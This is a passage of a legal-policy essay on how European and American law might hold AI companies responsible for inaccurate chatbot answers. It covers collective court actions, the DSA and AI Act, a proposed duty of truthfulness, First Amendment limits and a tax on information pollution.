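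The order came too late for the election. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended it until the end of the year because Meta needed time to make the changes safely. Meta made them on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until mid-March. Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta dropped its argument that it had complied with the Act, saying it would pursue that in a full trial. On 10 March the appeal court upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which is still only 100 days' worth of penalties. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. According to Fabbri, the group reported in May that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. All these rulings came in summary proceedings, which produce provisional orders, so Meta could still win at a full trial.

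### An order and a cheque

A judge deciding whether to grant an order can focus on what the company is doing, which is often the same for everyone. Meta's apps discarded every user's choice in the same way. The judge did not have to find out whether any particular user had believed something false, changed her vote or even wanted a chronological feed. In *Lloyd*, by contrast, the amount of compensation depended on what had happened to each person, which varied widely.

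Including unaffected people matters less when a collective action seeks an order than when it seeks damages. If an order lets ten million people keep a setting that only a few thousand will use, the others have received nothing they should have to give back. But a court that awards £750 each to millions of people, most of whom lost nothing, makes the company pay a very large sum for harm it did not cause. This is probably why European legislators have been more relaxed about orders. The Dutch rules, for example, are lighter for a group that pursues a public cause and does not claim damages.

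The disadvantage of an order is that it gives no money to the people already harmed, and little to whoever brings the case. The court refused Bits of Freedom's request for full reimbursement and ordered Meta to pay €4,697 towards its costs in the main appeal and the dispute over the delay. This can hardly have covered the work of several lawyers. An American citizen suit is better in this respect, but a Dutch group needs donors or lawyers who will work for low fees.

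The usefulness of a court order also depends on the duty it enforces. Meta now has to respect a user's choice of feed, but a chronological feed can contain just as many falsehoods as a profiled one. Fabbri asks whether people will use this control. Bits of Freedom won largely because the DSA contained a specific rule, and a judge could check compliance by opening an app. A judge could not so easily enforce a rule that a chatbot must be reasonably accurate unless it came with something like the measured limits in a water permit.

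### The Representative Actions Directive

Since June 2023, the EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 has required every member state to have a procedure for representative actions, in which an approved organisation, called a qualified entity, sues on behalf of consumers. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be a non-profit with at least a year of public work protecting consumers. It must also be independent of businesses with a financial interest in the case and publish its funding sources. Member states can set somewhat different conditions for domestic cases, and they can approve public bodies as well as private groups.

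Under the directive, a qualified entity can ask for an order, for redress such as compensation or refunds, or for both. To get an order, the entity does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless, and consumers do not have to sign up. For redress, national law still decides what counts as damage, so a claim like Lloyd's could fail under the directive too. Each country also decides whether its own residents must opt in to a redress claim, but people who live elsewhere always have to. Only 130 people joined the football shirt case, so an opt-in claim worth 50 cents per person has poor prospects.

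The trial judge in *Lloyd* called the case "officious litigation" whose main beneficiaries would be the funders and lawyers. The directive's rules on funding address the same concern. An outside funder may not steer an action against consumers' interests, for example by pressing for an early settlement, or pay for a suit against its own competitor. A judge who suspects a conflict of interest can make the organisation refuse or change the funding and, if necessary, deny it standing in that case. These safeguards are sensible, but they do not provide funding, and an organisation that cannot find an acceptable funder will mostly ask for court orders rather than damages.

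The directive covers only breaches of the EU laws on its list, and only if the breach harms or may harm the collective interests of consumers. The original list included the GDPR. Legislators added the DSA when they passed it in 2022, and later added the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, with effect from August 2026. Listing a law gives organisations a way to enforce its existing duties but adds no new ones.

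The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older law on the list, may be more useful against wrong answers. It forbids businesses to mislead consumers, and the EU Court applied it strictly in a 2015 case about UPC, a Hungarian cable company. UPC had given a customer the wrong end date for a period he had paid for. The court held that this was a misleading practice even though it affected only one person, UPC had not meant to deceive him, and he could have found the right date himself. If an airline's chatbot kept giving passengers the wrong refund deadline, a consumer group would have a good case for an order against the airline. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could argue that the law covers how a business sells or supplies its own product, and that a wrong answer about another company's refunds is just a defect in the service.

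### What the AI Act requires now

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed some of the Act's most demanding duties (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties most relevant to public information are now as follows.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover a careless wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 | Only if the system manipulated or deceived the user |
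| Technical documents and a training-data summary for general-purpose models, plus risk management for the most powerful ones | In force since August 2025 for new models | Not directly |
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI system, and label deepfakes and some AI text | In force since August 2026 | No, because it concerns where content came from |
| Accuracy and other standards for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Only for listed uses, such as credit scoring |

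A ban on AI "nudification" apps has applied since 2 December. The Act also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and the amendment gave providers of systems already on the market extra time to add them.

Labelling is the duty most relevant to a shared supply of information. A business that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A consumer group could ask a court to order a website full of unlabelled AI news to comply, without having to find a reader who believed any of it. The website could avoid the duty by having an editor check its articles and take responsibility for them, which might help readers more than a label would.

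Public authorities do most of the enforcement under the EU's AI Act. National authorities supervise most AI systems, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. The largest fines, for banned practices, can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority without showing an injury, but the authority decides how to respond. The Act itself does not give anyone a right to compensation.

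In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people claim compensation. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, required judges to presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

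Even if that proposal had survived, the chatbot user would still have had to prove that the company had broken an existing duty and that the output caused her loss, and she cannot prove causation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will not help her either. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a late fee.

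### Systemic risks and ChatGPT

The DSA comes closer than any American statute to making damage to public knowledge a company's legal responsibility. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks listed in the act include any actual or foreseeable negative effect on "civic discourse and electoral processes". The companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on the results.

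This duty addresses a societal harm in Smuha's sense. A company can breach it without misleading any identifiable person. The company must also look for the harm itself instead of waiting for a victim to notice, which is an advantage when the harm builds up slowly. In March 2024 the Commission asked Google Search, Bing and six platforms how they were handling the risks generative AI poses to elections, including false answers ("hallucinations").

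The same regime has covered ChatGPT since 31 August 2026. The Commission classified it as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It will have to consider how ChatGPT's errors affect civic discourse, but the Act sets no maximum error rate. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions the decision raises to be settled only through the Commission's supervision. A chatbot with 40 million monthly users in the EU would not have these duties, however inaccurate it was.

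The Commission is the main enforcer and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for more specific breaches, such as misleading account verification and withholding data from researchers. It has been slower to find that a company mismanaged a systemic risk. In July 2026 it reached a preliminary view that Meta had not properly assessed how the addictive design of its apps affects users' wellbeing, which is easier to study than the state of public debate.

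It is unclear whether a private group could enforce the systemic-risk duties. Meta argued in the Dutch case that recommendation systems were a matter for the Commission and other regulators, but the Amsterdam judges decided the case anyway. They enforced Article 38, which belongs to the same set of special duties for the largest services as the systemic-risk rules. The DSA also gives users a right to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach, and its listing in the Representative Actions Directive points towards private enforcement. But a judge can tell whether an app saves a user's setting much more easily than whether OpenAI has done enough to protect civic discourse. The judge might reasonably leave the second question to a regulator with access to the company's data. A group would have a better chance if OpenAI failed to publish a required report, since a judge would only have to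 order it to do so.

According to LexisNexis (2026), advocacy and consumer groups in Germany and the Netherlands have brought most of the known private suits under the Act so far. The first decisions apply only in the country where the court sits, so Bits of Freedom's victory did not change the feeds of Meta's users in Belgium.

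## Two proposals: environmental-style public rights and a duty of truthfulness

Bits of Freedom beat Meta because Dutch law let it sue for the public and Meta had broken a specific rule in the Digital Services Act (DSA). Most people harmed by bad information can't sue for the public and have no specific rule to rely on. Smuha would let members of the public act against harmful uses of AI without having been injured themselves. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a rule that would require AI companies to reduce careless errors in their models' answers.

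### Three borrowings from environmental law

Smuha chose environmental law as her model because harm from pollution, like societal harm from AI, often builds up slowly and is hard for any one person to prove. Legislators therefore decided that environmental protection should not depend on individuals being able and willing to go to court.

Smuha first borrows public oversight from environmental law. EU law requires an environmental impact assessment before a project likely to have significant effects can go ahead, and lets the public comment. Smuha wants similar assessments for AI systems that could affect democracy or the rule of law. A government department that planned to use AI in deciding benefit claims, for example, would have to assess those effects before buying the system, publish the assessment and invite comments. The system would then have to meet standards on matters such as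 accuracy and record-keeping, and independent auditors would check it.

The second is independent monitoring. Smuha suggests that a new or existing agency collect and publish information about AI's effects on society, as the European Environment Agency does for the state of the environment. Such an agency could look for slow damage that no single user would notice.

The third is a set of rights that anyone could use without showing harm. People could obtain information that public authorities hold about their AI systems, comment on plans to use AI, and go to court over a decision that broke these rules or other laws on AI. Smuha applies these rights mainly to public authorities but suggests exploring whether to extend them to private services that have become part of the public sphere, such as social media platforms. Without that extension, the rights would have little effect on a company's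 chatbot.

### The Aarhus Convention and Volkswagen's software

The model for these rights is the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty whose parties include the EU and its member states. Article 9(3) requires each party to let members of the public challenge "acts and omissions by private persons and public authorities" that break its environmental law. Countries may set criteria for who can sue. According to *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, the committee that oversees the treaty has said that countries need not let everyone sue over everything, but that their criteria may not shut out almost all environmental groups.

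A dispute over diesel cars tested the extent of these public rights. In 2015 Germany's motor transport authority ordered Volkswagen to remove software that weakened its cars' pollution controls on the road. Volkswagen's replacement software still reduced the controls below 15°C, and the average temperature in Germany is about 10°C. The authority approved it anyway, and Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group, asked a court to annul the approval.

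The German court thought the group lacked standing. Claimants in Germany must normally show that a decision has impaired their own rights, but the ban on such software protects the general public. An exception for approved environmental groups covered "projects", such as construction work, but not products such as cars. In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (2022), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that Germany could not exclude the group on this ground. A country may decide which groups qualify to sue, but it may not stop them from suing over whole categories of environmental law. The court's press summary, *Approved environmental associations must be able to bring legal proceedings* (2022), adds that software which weakens pollution controls for most of the year under normal driving conditions is illegal whatever the justification.

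Nobody had to show that the software had made them breathe more exhaust. A US federal court would have required at least one member of the group to have been injured personally.

### The limits that EU courts have kept

Article 9(3) does not bind judges directly, because it leaves too much to national criteria. The court therefore combined it with the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A group concerned about AI could rely on the Charter but would have no equivalent treaty, so legislators would probably have to add a right to sue to AI law.

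The EU's own courts are also much stricter than the national courts they supervise. The test from *Plaumann v Commission* (1963) usually requires a private party who challenges a general EU measure to show that it affects her individually, as a member of a closed group that was identifiable when the EU adopted the measure. Environmental groups almost never pass this test because environmental harm is diffuse. *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* criticises the difference between the courts as a double standard, and in 2017 the convention's committee found that the EU was breaking it.

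In 2021 the EU responded by widening a separate procedure that lets groups ask an EU institution to review its own decision. The earlier version was very narrow, and between 2007 and 2020 the European Commission found about 80% of the requests it received wholly or partly inadmissible.

These limits would be a serious problem for a group concerned about chatbots. If the group thought the Commission, which supervises OpenAI, had been too lenient, it would have to challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, where the *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* ruling would not help. An Aarhus-style law for AI would need either its own procedure for reviewing the Commission's decisions or a right for groups to sue the companies directly.

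### How much the AI Act took up

Smuha found that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act provided public oversight but gave the public no role. Legislators partly corrected this before adopting the Act in 2024.

| What Smuha wanted | What the Act as adopted provides |
|---|---|
| Public impact assessments | Public bodies and some companies must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, but need not consult the public |
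| Independent monitoring of effects on society | Authorities monitor compliance and serious incidents, but no agency has the task of tracking public knowledge |
| Access to information | A database lists high-risk systems and summarises public bodies' assessments, with some entries closed to the public |
| Participation in decisions | No general right |
| Access to justice without individual harm | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, but the Act creates no right to sue |

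The EU has postponed the impact assessments, among other duties. The Act also requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce "systemic risks", which it defines to include negative effects on society as a whole. A 2025 code of practice lists four such risks that these companies should always consider, including harmful manipulation. Careless mistakes are not manipulation, so a company could follow the code and still have an unreliable chatbot.

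The Act therefore adopted much of the proposed oversight but very little of the rest of the proposals. The Representative Actions Directive partly makes up for the missing right to sue, but it only lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers.

### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues define an answer as careless speech if the prompt calls for facts, a reasonable user would take the answer to be true, and the answer has at least one of several flaws. The answer may contain a false or invented fact, rely on one school of thought where there are several, omit essential context or give no sign of uncertainty. It may also cite no source, cite one that does not exist, or summarise a real one wrongly.

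An answer can therefore be careless even if every sentence in it is true. Wachter and colleagues consider subtle flaws more dangerous than blatant ones, because only an expert is likely to notice them.

Disinformation is false content spread to deceive people or profit from them. Careless speech requires no such intention, since an AI company usually wants its chatbot's answers to be right. A hallucination is a single invention, such as the political scandal that Microsoft's Bing made up when asked why Boris Johnson had been indicted, although he never was. Careless speech also includes the many small distortions that occur because a language model tends to reproduce whatever appears most often in its training data. Each one may leave a reader slightly misinformed. The larger harm comes from repetition, as people publish the answers and companies train new models on them.

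Wachter and colleagues compare this process to the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by using a dictionary to replace English words one at a time. The pages made Scots look like English in a funny accent, and few people who could have spotted the mistakes visited them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in January 2024 to answer in Scots, it treated the language in much the same way. They did not show that the Wikipedia pages had caused this, but AI companies do train their models on Wikipedia.

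### Looking for an existing duty

Wachter and colleagues examined whether European law might already require AI companies to tell the truth. They found several limited duties, none of which fits well.

| Area of law | What it requires | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression | People must not harm others' rights, such as reputation | It protects false statements as well as true ones |
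| Science and education | Researchers must be truthful, and state education must be objective and pluralistic | The duties fall mainly on researchers, schools and governments |
| Archives and libraries | Institutions must keep accurate records | National legislators would have to extend the duty to chatbots |
| Advertising | Advertisers must describe products accurately | The duty falls on a person who uses AI to write an advertisement, not on the AI's maker |
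| AI Act | Companies must disclose that content comes from AI | The origin of an answer does not show whether it is true |
| Product liability | Producers must compensate people for injury, damaged property or lost data | Being misinformed is none of these |
| Digital Services Act | The largest services must reduce systemic risks | Subtle errors do not fit neatly into the risks it lists |

In 2024 Wachter and colleagues doubted that the DSA would apply to a company such as OpenAI, but the Commission has since designated ChatGPT under it. Their other objection is still good, because a slightly wrong account of medieval history has no obvious effect on elections or civic debate.

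They found the most promising precedent in a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, the search box suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology". The court knew that the suggestions reflected other people's searches, but held that users expect them to have some real connection to the name and that Google was responsible for them. The Georgia court in *Walters v. OpenAI* expected readers to be more sceptical. The German ruling, however, required Google to act only once it knew of the problem, and it protected a named man's reputation, so it would not help someone given the wrong refund deadline.

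### The proposed duty and who decides what is true

Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech, which would apply to the makers of general-purpose models and of specialised products built on them. Companies would have to align their models with "ground truth", the reference information developers use to check a model's output. They would also have to draw on diverse and representative sources, report publicly on how they did this, and consult local people about contentious subjects.

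A duty of truthfulness raises the worry that the government would decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should have that power. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they describe truth-seeking as a fair process of argument in which nobody coerces or deceives anyone and everyone may question a claim. A chatbot that cites its sources, indicates uncertainty and describes the main rival views supports this process even when some of its output is wrong.

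The reply is reasonable as philosophy but hard for a judge to apply. Wachter and colleagues concede that people can justifiably disagree about whether a particular answer is careless, and a company needs to know in advance what the law requires. The difficulty mostly disappears when somebody has the authority to set the fact. An airline sets its own refund deadline, for example, so a judge can compare a chatbot's answer with the airline's published rules. If the question is what caused the First World War, which nobody has the authority to settle, a judge could check whether the chatbot's sources exist and support what it told the user, but could hardly decide whether it had given each school of historians enough space.

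The proposal also does not set a permitted error rate or say who could sue. The duty alone would leave the chatbot user with the same problems of proof. Smuha's rights alone would let a group go to court, but the group would have no rule about accuracy to enforce. With both, a European group could use evidence about the chatbot's answers in general to ask for an order against its maker. Congress could not copy the whole arrangement in federal court, because *Lujan* requires an injury whatever the statute provides.

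### Error as a discharge limit

Such a duty would be much easier to enforce with a numerical limit, such as the 2% in the hypothetical chatbot permit. Smuha acknowledges that AI's effects on society are harder to measure than an oil spill, but argues that even an abstract interest can be broken into measurable parts, as the World Justice Project does in its index of the rule of law. Such an index can help detect a decline, but a company facing a fine would dispute the choices that went into it.

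Some of the flaws that Wachter and colleagues list are easier to measure than others. It is easy to check whether a cited source exists, but harder to check whether it supports the claim. Incompleteness can't sensibly be counted, since every short answer leaves something out.

Even for deadlines, the people or systems that grade the answers will make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot's true error rate is 1.5%, below the 2% limit. Graders examine 10,000 answers, catch all 150 real errors and wrongly mark 1% of the correct answers as errors. They will report nearly 250 errors, or about 2.5%, and the company will appear to have broken the law. A larger sample would not help, because the graders would make the same proportion of mistakes. Rechecking the 250 answers would take little work and correct most of these mistakes, but it would not find errors that the graders had missed, so a regulator should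 also recheck some of the answers that passed.

Chatbot errors also differ from water pollution in that they increase alongside a benefit to the public. A factory that doubles its discharge at the same concentration puts twice as much mercury in the river without any benefit to the river, while a chatbot that answers twice as many questions at the same error rate also gives twice as many right answers. The law should therefore limit the error rate rather than the total number of errors, because a limit on the total would penalise an accurate chatbot for being widely used.

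But no limit on errors would stop knowledge from becoming more uniform, which is the effect for which Dolezal and colleagues found more evidence. A hundred million people could receive the same accurate answer based on the same few sources.

### False statements and the First Amendment

An American duty of truthfulness would also have to survive the First Amendment. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), Xavier Alvarez had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, the country's highest military decoration, which was a crime under federal law. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three.

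Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, found no general exception to the First Amendment for false statements and invoked the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thought the better remedy for a lie was a true reply, and suggested that the government publish a database of medal winners. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, agreed with the result for narrower reasons. He saw less danger in restricting false statements about easily verifiable facts than in restricting those about subjects like history, religion or social science. He also noted that laws against false statements usually have limits, such as requiring proof of harm to identifiable victims.

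Breyer's distinction would help a law confined to fees and deadlines. Counterspeech, Kennedy's preferred remedy, is also less effective against a chatbot, because usually only one person sees the answer and nobody else can correct it. But the lack of an identifiable victim, which makes it hard for a user to show standing, would also make it harder for the government to justify restricting speech. Alvarez also knew he was lying, whereas a duty of care would penalise honest mistakes, and courts usually treat penalties for honest mistakes as a greater threat to free speech.

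American courts have been reluctant to impose such a duty on publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A chatbot's answer is arguably more like a chart when it gives a filing deadline and more like the encyclopedia when it explains the French Revolution.

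The requirement to draw on a representative range of views would probably fail a First Amendment challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media platforms, Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims, and compared its chatbots to characters in video games (Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025)). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida refused to dismiss most of the case.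 She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to a report from Middle Tennessee State University.

The ruling is narrower than it sounds, because Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected and she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found it odd that a company could invoke a listener's right when it was not the listener. But *Murthy* does not rule out such a claim, because people who choose a chatbot and talk to it arguably have the specific connection that the readers in that case lacked.

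The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the ruling a mistake in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). The free-speech group FIRE argues in a brief that the ruling breaks with a tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media (FIRE). FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* also objects that Conway's analysis was cursory. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. It would be unwise to draft a law on the assumption that other judges will share her doubts, especially since Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that free-speech advocates are also stressing users' right to receive information.

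Conway also let product liability claims proceed over defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction suggests the best available defence of an American duty of truthfulness, which is that it would govern how a company designs and tests a product. Wachter and colleagues, writing about Europe, similarly direct their duty at model design. A company would answer that it cannot change the chatbot's error rate without changing what the chatbot tells people, and for most subjects that would be a reasonable objection.

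A duty to publish error rates is easier to defend under the First Amendment. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. The share of tax deadlines that a chatbot gets wrong fits that description fairly well, but a report on how much political misinformation it produces does not. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as misinformation.

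A numerical limit on errors about deadlines falls in between. Its chances would be reasonable if Congress confined it to verifiable facts and paid services, but much worse if it covered public knowledge in general.

### A charge on polluting output

A government could tax polluting output, as some governments tax carbon emissions, without having to find a plaintiff. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, built a model of an information market to study this approach. In the model, a single platform first decides how heavily to promote and moderate different content. Producers then choose between high-quality and low-quality content, and consumers decide whether to spend effort checking what they read. In the "Polluted Information Equilibrium", nobody can gain by changing their own behavior alone, although everyone together could do better.

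The central assumption is that AI can easily replace people in making low-quality content but mainly assists them in making high-quality content. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above one when inputs readily replace each other and below one when they work better together. Zhang and Zhang set it at 1.5 for low-quality content and 0.75 for high-quality content. At their baseline prices, and with AI and labour weighted equally for both kinds of content, a 10% fall in the price of AI cuts the cost of low-quality content by about 7.5% and that of high-quality content by about 4%. Cheaper AI therefore encourages more low-quality content.

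The model has three market failures, each with its own remedy. Producers do not pay for the harm their low-quality content does, so the government taxes each unit by the harm one more unit would cause. The platform promotes too much of this content because it earns money from attention, so the law requires it to weigh users' welfare as well as its own profit. Consumers who check facts make the whole market more reliable but get no reward for helping others, so they check too little. Mandatory labels showing where content came from would make quality easier to judge.

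In the chatbot example, suppose the $50 million in losses came from 200 million careless answers. The average harm is 25 cents an answer, so a tax of that amount on each would cost the company $50 million. If $20 million of extra testing would prevent all the errors, the company would pay for the testing. The government would still need a good estimate of the average loss and the number of wrong answers.

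Zhang and Zhang propose adjusting the tax over time using an Information Pollution Index with four parts: low-quality content's share of attention, the economic loss it causes, the decline of trust, and how far AI's ability to generate content exceeds the ability of tools to detect it. The tax would rise when the index was above its target and fall when it was below. They suggest measuring attention by share of views, and trust by whether users who see more low-quality content are more likely to leave a platform. Somebody would still have to decide which content was low-quality, because the model assumes this is already known.

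Zhang and Zhang tested the model only in a computer simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, using parameters they chose rather than estimated from real data. Combining several policies raised welfare by 2.3%, the largest gain of any option, but pollution fell only slightly, from 0.774 to 0.753 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the measure of trust got worse. The simulated "tax" increased the platform's share of producers' revenue rather than taxing only low-quality content. The index was strongly correlated with welfare (-0.839), partly because lost welfare is one of its four components.

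The model also leaves out the possibility that cheaper AI could lower consumers' checking costs. AI can help people check facts, as the chatbots did when they debunked propaganda in the NPR comparison. In the simulation, lowering checking costs reduced pollution to 0.612, so including this effect could weaken the prediction that cheaper AI makes the market worse.

Zhang and Zhang recognise that controls on information pollution could lead to censorship. In the United States, a tax would still be subject to the First Amendment. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down a sales tax that exempted some magazines because of their subject matter, and a tax on false answers would also depend on content. The AI company could easily show standing to challenge it, since the tax bill would be a concrete injury.
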